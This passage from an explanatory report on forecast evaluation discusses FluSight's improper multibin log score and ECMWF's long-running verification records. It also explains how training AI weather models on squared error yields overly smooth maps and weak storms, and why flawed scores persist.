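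The altered forecasts of illness levels one week ahead split into separate spikes of probability. A spike at 3.0% earns credit for any result from 2.5% to 3.5%, so a team doesn't need to put probability on every value in that range. Bracher doubted that public health experts could use such forecasts.

This is a small test, covering one team's national forecasts for one season. If the team's original forecasts were wider than necessary, part of the improvement could come from narrowing them, which would have helped under a proper score as well. The averages in the table can't separate that effect from the gain due to the score being improper. But the proof doesn't depend on this test, which mainly shows that the expected gain can occur with real data.

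Bracher strongly doubted that any team had consciously gamed the score. He was more concerned that teams might do it without noticing. Forecasters commonly tune a model by trying different settings on past seasons and keeping the ones that score best. If forecasts that are too narrow score better, this tuning will select settings that produce them.

This would be hard to spot in a bell-shaped forecast. Suppose a team's errors for illness levels have a standard deviation of 0.5 points (a variance of 0.25). Blurring over 11 bins adds 0.10 to the variance of the submitted forecast, so the blurred forecast matches the errors when the submitted one has a variance of about 0.15, or a standard deviation of 0.39 points. A team that tried several widths on past data would settle near 0.39 and publish forecasts more than a fifth too narrow. Its 95% ranges would contain the outcome only about 87% of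 the time. The forecasts would have no spikes or gaps to raise suspicion, and the team could sincerely believe it had found the best setting.

### The case for the multibin score

Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019) responded in the same journal with *Reply to Bracher*. Two of the eight authors worked at CDC and one at Los Alamos. Both sides agreed on the mathematics, since Bracher notes that Reich and his co-authors also mention that the score is improper. The reply is about which scores are useful in public health, and its subtitle gives the goal as scoring forecasts "to maximize public health interpretability".

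There is a good case for that goal. The Los Alamos team's original skill of 0.74 means that the team typically gave about a 74% chance to the range within half a point of what happened, which an official can understand without knowing any statistics. The ordinary log score has no such simple interpretation when the bins are narrow. If a team spreads 74% evenly over 11 bins, each bin gets less than 7%, and the skill comes out at 0.07. That looks terrible, even though the forecast could be very good. Officials who see such numbers may decide the forecasts are worthless and stop using them, in which case a proper score would be of little benefit to them.

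The tolerance also reflects a limit of the data. When the final figure may differ from the first by several tenths of a percentage point, a score based on a single bin one tenth of a point wide depends partly on luck. Coarser bins would reduce this problem and keep the log score proper, but they would bring back the edge problem illustrated by a peak of 5.99%. Counting neighbouring bins on both sides avoids that problem because the counted range is always centred on the outcome.

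Some of these benefits are weaker than they look. McGowan and colleagues found that even with the tolerance, short-term forecasts scored worse when CDC later made larger revisions to the data behind them. The skill figure also depends heavily on how the rules define a near miss. When the researchers re-scored the 2015/16 forecasts with the previous year's rule, the median skill for national illness levels one week ahead fell from 0.66 to 0.34. An official who sees only the skill figure can't tell how much of it comes from the tolerance.

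A more basic difficulty is that officials read the forecasts as well as the scores. In 2015/16, CDC set up a public web page to show the forecasts during the season. If teams change their forecasts to raise their multibin scores, officials get an easily understood score for forecasts that no longer match what the teams believe. In the example with 91% on week 3, the forecast would mislead anyone who planned around it.

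The reply includes average scores over several seasons and geographical levels. Bracher cautions that these are not directly comparable with his own figures, which cover one season at the national level. A wider sample is better for judging how much the choice of score matters in practice, but the score is improper regardless of sample size. The lack of any sign of deliberate gaming is a reasonable argument that the incentive had done limited damage so far. It is weaker evidence against tuning, which would leave few visible traces.

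Bracher suggested evaluating the forecasts with a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and reporting more easily interpreted measures alongside it. Officials could then still receive the 74% figure. This works only if that figure stays secondary, because teams that expect readers to rank them by it will have the old incentive again.

### The return to the ordinary log score

Bracher and colleagues record that FluSight went back to the ordinary log score, with a floor of −10, after the 2018/19 edition. Forecasts of influenza-like illness continued through 2019/20, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) evaluates them with the exponential of the log score. FluSight adopted the WIS when it began forecasting hospital admissions.

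The dates don't show whether Bracher's letter led to the change. His letter was in press in September 2019, and the reply appeared online on 26 September, after the 2018/19 season had ended. CDC and the teams updated the rules every year, and in two earlier seasons the first forecasts were due on 20 October and 2 November. If 2019/20 followed the same pattern, CDC and the teams would have been working on the new rules at about the time the letter came out.

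The decision to drop the score could have come before or after the letter was published. Bracher thanks Reich in the extended note for discussing the letter's points, so the criticism may have reached people close to the challenge before publication. But people involved in FluSight knew that the score was improper and could have decided to drop it without prompting. Given this timing, the letter could have caused the change, hastened it or had no effect.

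Even a strictly proper score makes honesty the best strategy only for teams that want the best expected score. FluSight also had winners, and Biggerstaff and colleagues identify the winning entry for 2014/15. Under any of these scores, a team that cares only about coming first may have a reason to hedge by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one reports 70%. If the other does too, they tie. If the other reports 71%, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event happens, which both consider 70% likely. Forecasters have often assumed that such incentives fade as the number of events grows. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this is not generally true, however many events the competition includes.

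## Watching what forecasters learn to do: AI weather models and squared error

A third way to find a fault in a score is to train a system to optimize that score and then look at its forecasts. Weather researchers ended up doing this on a large scale. From about 2022, machine-learning models trained to reduce squared error began to beat the best physics-based forecasts on root mean square error (RMSE), a standard measure for single forecasts. But the machine-learning models produced maps that were too smooth and storms that were often too weak.

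For forecasts $f_i$ and observed values $o_i$,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2}$$

For a global forecast, the average runs over every grid point and date, with less weight on the small grid cells near the poles.

### The double penalty

Imagine a row of five grid cells. A storm drops 10 mm of rain on the middle cell and none on the others.

| Forecast (mm in each cell) | Total squared error | RMSE (mm) |
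| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 (perfect) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 (one cell off) | 200 | 6.3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (no storm) | 100 | 4.5 |
| 0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 0 (smoothed out) | 67 | 3.7 |

The forecast that is one cell off has a squared error of 100 for the rain missing from the middle cell and another 100 for the rain in the wrong cell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that missed the storm altogether would get only the first 100, and one that spread the rain over three cells would get even less.

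Now suppose the forecaster knows in advance only that the storm will hit one of the three middle cells, each with equal probability. Putting the whole storm in the middle cell has an expected squared error of 133, because it costs nothing a third of the time and 200 otherwise. Forecasting no storm costs 100. The smoothed forecast costs 67 wherever the storm lands. It is the average of the three possible outcomes, and no other single forecast has a lower expected squared error. For any uncertain quantity $Y$ with mean $\mu$,

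$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-Y)^2\bigr] = (f-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

and the forecaster can change only the first term, which is zero when $f = \mu$. The same rule made 140 the best forecast of hospital admissions in the first section. On a map, though, it produces weather that cannot happen. The smoothed forecast has light rain in three cells, while every possible outcome has heavy rain in one.

This problem arises because people tend to read a weather map as a picture of weather that could occur. Checking whether honest forecasts score best would not reveal the problem, because a forecaster asked for the mean scores best by honestly reporting the mean.

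Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing squared error favours. Take a variable measured as departures from its average and scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If the forecasts have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcomes, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho$$

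which is smallest when $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, forecasts that vary as much as the real weather score 1, and halving their departures from the average lowers this to 0.75. Forecasting the average every day also scores 1. So once the correlation drops below 0.5, forecasts with realistic variability do worse than a constant forecast with no skill.

The same calculation applies separately to weather features of each size. Small features are usually the hardest to predict, so they lose the most, and they lose more in longer-range forecasts.

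### Models trained on squared error

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) gave machine-learning researchers a common dataset and a few simple metrics for comparing global forecasts. The first models tested on it were far less accurate than the physics-based ones. Less than three years later, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presented a Google DeepMind model that did better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast and the leading physics-based single forecast. GraphCast had a lower RMSE on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Training adjusted its 36.7 million parameters to reduce squared error in forecasts up to three days ahead.

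Lam and colleagues acknowledged that this encouraged blurring and tested how much it had helped. They blurred each model's forecasts with a filter fitted to minimize that model's RMSE, then compared the two models again. GraphCast still had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the combinations. This is good evidence that most of its wins did not depend on smoothing, although a count of wins doesn't show how far the margins shrank. GraphCast also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than HRES.

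*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), an updated benchmark, scored several models on the weather of 2020. Alongside RMSE, it included power spectra, which show how much a map varies at each scale, from continent-sized patterns down to small ones. For wind, humidity and rain, the AI models lost small-scale variation during the first three days of a forecast, after which most of their spectra stayed roughly constant. The models were trained on forecasts of one to three days, so they had apparently learned the amount of blur that worked best over that range.

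ECMWF's ensemble is a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and averaging them gives a map that gets blurrier with lead time. Beyond three to six days, this average had a lower RMSE than any of the leading AI models that produced single forecasts, even though, as Rasp and colleagues point out, it isn't a realistic forecast.

They also found errors that matter more directly to users. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, predicted the track of Hurricane Laura reasonably well but not its strength. For rain, the blurrier models ranked higher on RMSE and lower on SEEPS, a score based on categories of rainfall. GraphCast's wind speeds were too low on average, and increasingly so at longer lead times. It had learned the west–east and south–north parts of the wind separately. If a 10 m/s wind is equally likely to blow north or south, the average is zero, so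 the best forecast under squared error is calm air when strong wind is certain. (Pangu-Weather did not have this bias.)

Subich and colleagues at Canada's weather service measured the loss of detail in GraphCast. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, but by day five its forecasts had lost a quarter of the natural variation at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at most shorter wavelengths. Its five-day forecast placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position but made it unrealistically weak. Storm Ciarán, which hit Britain and France in November 2023, gave a similar result. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports that Charlton-Perez and colleagues found AI models generally got the storm's track right but missed the strength of its winds. Physics-based models did better, even at similar resolution.

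AIFS Single, the single-forecast version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, has the same problem. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes the model's overly smooth fields to training on squared error and warns that the model underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones.

### Why an old flaw became costly

Meteorologists were writing about the double penalty by 1995. At that time it mainly complicated comparisons between models, since a finer-resolution model predicts more small features and so has more chances to misplace them. A physics-based model calculates the weather from equations of motion, which produce sharp storms whether or not sharp storms score well. Developers could see a disappointing RMSE, look at the maps, and decide that the new version was better anyway.

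GraphCast had no such equations to keep its storms sharp. It was trained on past weather to reduce squared error, so if weakening a storm reduced the error, training adjusted the parameters to weaken it. In a coarser version of the model, Subich and colleagues tracked how strong forecast features with a wavelength of about 400 km were relative to the real ones, and how well the two correlated, as training progressed. The model learned to smooth these features faster than it learned to predict them. After the first adjustments, relative strength and correlation rose and fell almost together, as the rule $\sigma = \rho$ predicts.

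Bracher had worried that FluSight teams would drift towards overconfident forecasts by keeping whichever settings scored best on past seasons. Training a neural network takes that process much further, adjusting millions of settings hundreds of thousands of times. The flaw in RMSE had been tolerable when people used the metric to judge finished models, but it shaped the forecasts themselves once models were trained to minimize squared error.

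### When the average is the right forecast

RMSE still suits users who want the expected value, and for them the smoothed map is correct. In the five-cell example, a water company that wants to know how much rain to expect in one of the middle cells should use 3.3 mm. Rasp and colleagues accept that forecasts of average weather are good enough for some applications. Smoothing also preserves large-scale patterns, which helps explain why models that produce blurred forecasts can predict cyclone tracks so well.

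But someone who has to prepare for flooding above 8 mm gets no warning from a forecast of 3.3 mm, even though the chance of flooding is one in three. An ensemble can serve both users, because the water company can average its members and the flood planner can count how many exceed 8 mm. Nobody can recover the separate members from a map that shows only their average.

### Changing what the models train on

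One response was to repair squared error. In the notation used above, it splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho = (\sigma-1)^2 + 2\sigma(1-\rho)$$

The first part penalises features that are too weak or too strong. The second penalises features that don't line up with the real ones, but a model can reduce this penalty simply by making its features fainter. Subich and colleagues removed that option by replacing the $\sigma$ in the second part with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1:

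$$(\sigma-1)^2 + 2\max(\sigma^2, 1)(1-\rho)$$

This is smallest at $\sigma = 1$ for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.5, halving the forecast's variability now raises the penalty from 1 to 1.25 instead of lowering it to 0.75. They retrained GraphCast with the new formula applied at each scale. The retrained model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the ECMWF data it learned from, and its position errors were no worse. They report that the finest scale at which the model behaves realistically improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. But the two figures mark different faults, since the original model has too little variation at scales below 1,250 km and the new one has too much below 160 km in long forecasts.

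Another response was to train models to produce ensembles. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe an ECMWF model that takes random noise as an extra input, so that each run gives a different forecast. During training it makes two or four forecasts from the same starting point, and a version of the CRPS scores them together. For an ensemble, the CRPS can be written as

$$\text{average distance from members to outcome} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average distance between members}$$

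If every member predicts the same blurred average, the second term is zero and the ensemble gets no credit for spread. In the example with three possible storm locations, the smoothed map has an expected CRPS of 13.3 mm, summed over the cells. The expected CRPS falls to 6.7 mm for a large ensemble in which every member has a full-strength storm and a third of the members place it in each location.

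As hoped, members of the AIFS-CRPS ensemble kept realistic detail ten days ahead, while the AIFS version trained on squared error lost it. For most variables above the surface, AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Lang and colleagues note that diffusion models, which generate a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field, also keep their small-scale detail. Many of these models use squared error to train the noise-removal step, so whether a model loses detail depends on how squared error is used in training.

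The CRPS can also miss unrealistic patterns, because developers usually apply it to each location separately. Suppose an ensemble gives each of the three cells a one-in-three chance of a storm, independently of the others. About 30% of its members would have no storm and 26% would have two or three, yet it would have the same expected CRPS as the ensemble with exactly one storm per member. Researchers have therefore added terms that compare whole patterns. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score optimisation* (2025) scores broad and fine patterns separately, and reports better control of small-scale variation with no loss of skill. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) adds a CRPS term for the spectrum of a regional forecast.

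Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared several such choices in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*. Models trained on three different scores had broadly similar skill on standard measures. In a separate set of tests, every method that explicitly accounted for scale made the forecast spectra more realistic. Someone checking only the standard measures could easily have missed this benefit. ECMWF put the multi-scale approach into daily use on 12 May 2026, in version 2 of its AIFS ensemble.

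### How ECMWF now evaluates its AI forecasts

ECMWF's annual evaluation first covered machine-learning forecasts in 2025. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compares AIFS Single with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the physics-based forecast, largely on measures that ECMWF already used. Judged by anomaly correlation for large-scale flow, the AI models' forecasts stay as good as the physics-based forecast for about a third of a day longer. For temperature and wind near the ground, the comparison uses RMSE and includes another AI model, Aurora. Both measures favour smooth forecasts, so a lead on either probably overstates the advantage for someone who needs realistic detail. Haiden and colleagues note, when comparing weather centres in the tropics, that smoother forecasts can help to reduce RMSE.

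The evaluation also covers cyclone tracks. In *Forecast performance 2025*, a summary for ECMWF's newsletter, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS cuts cyclone position errors substantially but generally has larger intensity errors than the physics-based forecasts, because its cyclones are too weak. ECMWF's technical advisory committee, which represents the countries that use the forecasts, had noted both findings in October 2025.

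By 2026, ECMWF was willing to accept a worse RMSE. Its scorecard for AIFS Single version 2 lists forecast activity, a measure of how much the forecasts vary, next to RMSE and anomaly correlation. Activity went up, and the other two got slightly worse. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, describe this as a trade-off and consider the new version more useful despite its lower skill on those two measures. (Some of the worst results, for Arctic temperatures, had a different cause, a change in how ECMWF represents snow on sea ice.)

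RMSE remains a common way to rank models. *GraphCast-Mamba* (October 2026) used it to compare a new model with two versions of GraphCast and with ECMWF's ensemble mean. Ten days ahead, the ensemble mean still had the lowest RMSE on all 12 quantities tested.

Checking the spectrum helps, but a model could pass that check by adding random small-scale noise to a blurred map. Subich and colleagues tested for this by combining nine forecasts started 12 hours apart into an ensemble. The CRPS improved and the RMSE of the ensemble's average barely changed, which suggests the restored detail was more than noise. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model on the same score, and recommend also judging AI models on criteria where they do badly. They admit that such criteria are hard to find systematically. Faults such as rain over a desert are usually found when an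 experienced person looks at the maps.

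## Deciding whether to change: why known flaws persist

People often keep using a score after someone has shown that it is flawed. FluSight kept the multibin log score through 2018/19 although people involved knew it was improper, and weather services kept the ETS after Hogan and colleagues showed in 2010 that it was not equitable. Economists have a theory, called path dependence, of why inferior standards survive. They disagree about whether keeping such a standard is a mistake, and the same question arises for scores.

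### How an early choice can stick

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a series of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including accidents, can strongly influence the outcome. David's example is the typewriter keyboard, for which Christopher Sholes and the Remington company developed the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly by moving keys around to stop the typebars jamming. Other inventors soon built typewriters that avoided this problem, and a rival layout put the letters DHIATENSOR in its main row, enough to spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY still became the standard in the 1890s, although there were no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

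David gives three reasons why QWERTY persisted. First, a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more people a reason to train on them. Third, retraining typists was hard and rearranging the keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

Researchers likewise get more from a score that other people report, because they can compare results. Each new paper that uses the score adds to this advantage. Switching to a different score also takes work, because researchers may have to recalculate old results or retune their models.

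Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the idea into a model. People choose one after another, in random order, between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Someone who naturally prefers B will still pick A if

$$a + s\,n_A > b + s\,n_B, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}$$

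Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, $a$ and $b$ are what the technologies would be worth to this person if nobody else used them, and $s$ is the value that each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose research groups are choosing between two scores, A and B. Each group values its preferred score 10 points more than the other, and each earlier user of a score adds 1 point to its value. At first every group follows its own preference, and the lead changes at random. Once A is 11 groups ahead, even the groups that prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. On average, it takes 121 choices for either score to get this far ahead. The winner depends on the order in which the groups chose, and it may not be the score that would have served them better. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations can make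 this worse, since people may choose a technology because they expect others to.

### When persistence is not a mistake

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that economists were using "path dependence" for three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice is hard to undo but was as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, people later discover that another choice would have been better, but they could not have known this when they chose. Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable mistake, because people pass up an option that they know, or could find out, is worth switching to.

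VHS and Betamax were technically very similar, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, although many people believed Betamax was superior and saw its defeat as an example of a bad standard winning. The VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States in 1977, they could record for four hours, while Betamax machines could record for two. VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

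Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that avoidable mistakes should be uncommon, because someone can usually profit by preventing them. They apply a table of payoffs from Arthur to firms choosing between two towns. Town A is better for the first firms to arrive, but town B is better once many firms are there. If 100 firms will eventually come, someone who owned all the land in B could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting the early ones, compared with 1,450 for the owner of A, so B should win.

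David's later reply, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. So both sides accept that a standard's survival doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake.

Forecast scores fit all three of Liebowitz and Margolis's categories of path dependence. ECMWF tracks how far ahead its forecasts stay above a correlation of 80%, while US forecasters treat 60% as the limit of usefulness. Either threshold works, so the choice is first-degree path dependence. The name "equitable threat score" is closer to the second degree, because when the score was named, nobody had checked how it treated random forecasts. The multibin score is the best candidate for the third degree, because FluSight had already used a proper score in 2014/15 and could have gone back to it at any time. But supporters of the multibin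 score thought health officials would understand it better, and if that benefit was large enough, keeping it was not a mistake.

The argument about landowners works less well for scores. Nobody owns the ETS, and nobody would make money by persuading thousands of meteorologists to give it up. CDC, by contrast, could change FluSight's score for every team at once, which may help explain why the multibin score lasted only four seasons.

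### Long records

ECMWF's 80% threshold applies to the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. This is roughly 5.5 km up, and maps of it show the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. If $f_i$ is the forecast height at a grid point, $o_i$ is the height in ECMWF's later analysis of the actual weather, and $c_i$ is the long-term average, the correlation is

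$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i (f_i-c_i)(o_i-c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-c_i)^2\,\sum_i (o_i-c_i)^2}}$$

(The centred version also subtracts the map's average departure from $c_i$.) A perfect forecast scores 1, or 100%. The correlation falls as forecasts reach further ahead, and ECMWF records how far ahead forecasts are when the monthly average drops below 80%. Its curves for Europe and the two hemispheres outside the tropics go back to 1981.

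The anomaly correlation favours smooth forecasts. Suppose large weather features have a variance of 1 and small ones 0.25, and a model predicts the large features with a correlation of 0.9 and the small ones no better than chance. If its maps include realistic small features, the overall correlation is 0.9/1.25, or 72%. If it leaves them out, the correlation rises to 0.9/√1.25, or 80.5%, just enough to pass ECMWF's threshold. The real effect is weaker, because 500 hPa height has much less small-scale variation than this.

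In 2025 the curve also missed a good year. Haiden and colleagues saw no clear improvement in it, although several other measures were at or near their best values:

| Measure | Result in the 2025 evaluation |
| --- | --- |
| Range at which the 500 hPa anomaly correlation falls to 80% | Consistently high, no clear improvement |
| RMSE of six-day forecasts of 500 hPa height | Lowest 12-month average so far in both hemispheres |
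| CRPS skill of the ensemble five days ahead | Highest so far |
| SEEPS for rain, compared with a reference forecast | Close to its highest level |
| Share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors | Down from about 7% to 3% over 20 years |

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the year's improvement in forecast skill the largest in over a decade. ECMWF measures the improvement against forecasts based on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made with a fixed version of the model. Weather that is unusually easy or hard to predict affects both sets of forecasts, so comparing them removes much of its influence.

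Haiden and colleagues give two reasons for the flat curve. The weather is easier to predict in some years than in others, which hides gradual progress, and ECMWF's single forecast has improved less than its ensemble. But when ECMWF compared the ensemble before and after the upgrade, the anomaly correlation improved in 73% of the comparisons, as did the CRPS. So the score can still help developers choose between two versions of a model, even when its long-term curve changes little from year to year.

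ECMWF publishes the same set of plots every year so that readers can compare them. Other centres also rely on anomaly correlation. *Global Model Verification (Medium-Range Weather)*, a page from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, charts it from 1984 to 2025, and a page from the US Global Climate and Weather Modeling Branch describes it as a universally accepted standard among forecasting centres and the WMO. If ECMWF dropped the measure, it would lose a way to compare its forecasts with those of other centres and with its own past forecasts.

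The United States has an even longer record. Its weather service introduced the S1 score in 1947 to evaluate its own forecasters, according to Hirano, in *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*. S1 measures errors in the pressure gradient, which is how quickly pressure changes from place to place:

$$S1 = 100 \times \frac{\sum |\text{error in the forecast gradient}|}{\sum \text{forecast or observed gradient, whichever is larger}}$$

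The annual average score (lower is better) for forecasts of sea-level pressure about a day and a half ahead fell from 65.3 in 1948 to 34.4 in 1993. Easier weather can explain little of the later progress, because one US model that stayed essentially unchanged after 1981 improved only from 48.4 to 47.1 by 1993, while the main model improved from 49.6 to 34.4.

White, Yang and Tallapragada (2018), in *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System*, still use S1 to show progress since the 1950s. By 2018, three-day forecasts had reached a level that meteorologists considered perfect in 1954. Hirano (1988), in *S1 Score Verification October 1975-December 1987*, explains the service's continued use of S1 by calling it "easy to calculate and simple to use". He doesn't mention the long record, though that is clearly what makes S1 useful to White and colleagues.

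S1 has faults too. Hirano notes that noisy forecast maps get worse scores than smooth ones. The formula also encourages forecasters to exaggerate gradients, because a stronger forecast can increase the number on the bottom. If the observed gradient is 10, a forecast of 5 scores 50, but a forecast of 15, with an error of the same size, scores 33. Suppose there is a probability $p$ of a strong gradient at some place and otherwise there will be none. Strengthening the forecast by one unit adds $1-2p$ to the expected error and $1-p$ to the expected number on the bottom. For a forecaster whose overall score is $S$, this lowers S1 whenever

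$$p > \frac{100-S}{200-S}$$

At the 1948 average, forecasting a strong gradient improved the expected score if the chance of one was above 26%. At the 1993 average, the threshold was 40%, closer to the 50% that applies under plain absolute error. Better forecasts had weakened the incentive to forecast strong gradients, even though the formula hadn't changed.

Keeping a formula doesn't guarantee a consistent record. The US weather service changed the places it used for S1 in 1964, and in 1975 the record switched from forecasts made by people to forecasts made by computer. The US Weather Prediction Center has anomaly correlations for its forecasts from 1976 to 1996. It then lost the computing resources to continue, and when it resumed in 2000 it used a different long-term average. Because the score is based on departures from that average, the two parts of the record are not strictly comparable.

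### Copying

Bracher lists 12 papers that adopted the multibin score, one published in 2017, three in 2018 and eight in 2019. One of the 12 is McGowan and colleagues' evaluation of the 2015/16 challenge. Seven of the other 11 have a first author who also worked on that evaluation, and two more come from a lead author on the Los Alamos work.

So most of this copying happened among people connected with FluSight. They had good reason to use its score, since it let them compare a new model with the official results. David described the same kind of advantage for typists and typewriters. But one of the remaining papers forecast Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Using FluSight's score had much less benefit there, because the paper had no influenza ranking to match.

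Papers that use a flawed score make it harder to replace, because readers can't directly compare their results with those reported under a new score. These papers also make the score look independently supported, since a newcomer who finds 12 papers using it may assume that 12 groups of researchers checked it.

### Systems tuned to the old score

A change of score also affects forecasting systems that people have tuned to it. Ensembles are a simple case, because their organisers may choose how much weight to give each model by testing different weights on past seasons. Take Bracher's example of a season that is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5, and suppose an ensemble combines the honest forecast with a model that always claims to be certain of week 4. The expected scores of the combined forecast are:

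| Weight on the overconfident model | Multibin log score | Ordinary log score, with a floor of −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −0.27 | −1.10 |
| 50% | −0.12 | −1.33 |
| 100% | 0 | −6.67 |

Under the multibin score, the ensemble's organisers would give the overconfident model all the weight. If FluSight then returned to the ordinary log score and the organisers kept those weights, the ensemble would score very badly. They could fix this by recalculating the weights, which is easy if they have the old forecasts. Retuning the models inside the ensemble would take more work, since their developers may also have used the multibin score to choose settings.

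Weather models are harder to retune. For its 2024 upgrade, ECMWF cut by 16% its estimates of error in the short forecasts that it blends with new observations, and made some of the ensemble's starting disturbances 15% smaller. Haiden and colleagues describe the final version as a compromise between several kinds of verification. If ECMWF gave one kind more weight, it might have to look for a new compromise. Changing the metric may also mean retraining an AI model that was trained on squared error, as Subich and colleagues did with GraphCast.

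When forecasters tune heavily to a score, the score becomes harder to replace, but its faults also get into their forecasts. The difficulty of changing the score is therefore a poor reason to keep it. Leaving the overconfident ensemble alone would do harm even if FluSight never changed its score.

### Names and habit

The name "Equitable Threat Score" (ETS) is still in use despite evidence against it. Hogan and colleagues advised calling it the Gilbert skill score in 2010, but ECMWF keeps the old name in its user guide for Cycle 50r1, the 2026 version of its forecasting system. The guide says that forecasters often use the score for rain and illustrates it with forecasts from 2016.

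Long records and tuning can't explain why a score keeps a misleading name, because renaming it would not change any of the numbers. More likely, people keep the name out of habit and because colleagues already recognise it. As a result, readers may believe the score has a property it lacks.

The lack of that property hardly matters with a year of daily forecasts for each station, as in ECMWF's example. The guide also describes calculating the score separately for each station before averaging, which avoids the false skill that Hamill and Juras found in pooled data. False skill is a more serious problem than the name, so ECMWF benefits more from this method than it would from renaming the score.

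### Weighing a change

Replacing a score makes sense when the harm it would go on doing is greater than the cost of the change. If a flawed score does harm worth $h$ each year, people would otherwise use it for $T$ more years, and switching costs $C$, the case for switching is

$$hT > C$$

Nobody can put exact figures on these quantities, but the inequality helps show what belongs in the decision. It includes the loss of comparability but not the effort already put into the old score, which switching won't recover. The loss of comparability tends to grow as a record gets longer and more people tune their systems to the score, so a score is usually easier to correct in its second year than in its twentieth.

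A flawed score can do harm through the behaviour it encourages and through the wrong choices people make when they rely on its rankings. Those wrong choices can matter even if nobody games the score. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch recreated four forecasts from 1950 that were among the first made by electronic computer. Judged by RMSE, assuming no change in the weather beat the computer in three of the four cases. The S1 score was more favourable to the computer, and Lynch concludes that all four forecasts had some skill. Someone deciding in 1950 whether to fund more computer forecasting could have decided differently depending on which score they used.

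Here is a rough comparison of four cases:

| Score and use | Behaviour it encourages | Effect on rankings | Cost of breaking the record | Cost of retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETS for rain, with many forecasts per station | Random guessing gains almost nothing | Almost none from that flaw | High, with decades of results | Low |
| Multibin score in FluSight | Forecasts that are too narrow | Could reorder close competitors | Low, with four seasons and archived forecasts | Moderate |
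| ECMWF's 80% curve | Some smoothing | Small for 500 hPa height | High, with records since 1981 | Low if other scores guide development |
| Squared error for training AI weather models | Blurred maps and weak storms | Can favour blurred forecasts | Low if RMSE is still published | High, because models need retraining |

The case for change is strongest for the multibin score and for squared error in training. FluSight could easily replace the multibin score. Squared error is harder to replace in AI weather models, but it leads them to forecast storms that are too weak, which is a serious fault when people use the forecasts to prepare. Meteorologists would gain very little by replacing the ETS only because random forecasts average slightly above zero.

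The comparison also depends on whether anyone has kept the old forecasts. FluSight's are public, so researchers can rescore them with a new rule. Replacing S1 back to 1948 would require finding and measuring the original forecast maps.

Institutions can reasonably publish a flawed score next to a better one if the old score has something the new one lacks, such as a long history or an easy interpretation, and if nobody uses it to award prizes, train models or approve upgrades. They should explain the flaw wherever they publish the old score. Publishing both fails if people still base decisions on the old score, as ECMWF would have done in 2026 if it had rejected version 2 of AIFS Single to protect its RMSE and anomaly correlation.

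## Choosing a new score for epidemic forecasts

FluSight first replaced the multibin score with the ordinary log score, so forecasters were no longer rewarded for making their forecasts too narrow. To avoid scores of minus infinity, it raised every score below −10 to −10. Bracher and colleagues note that a log score with this floor is no longer proper.

### The floor of −10

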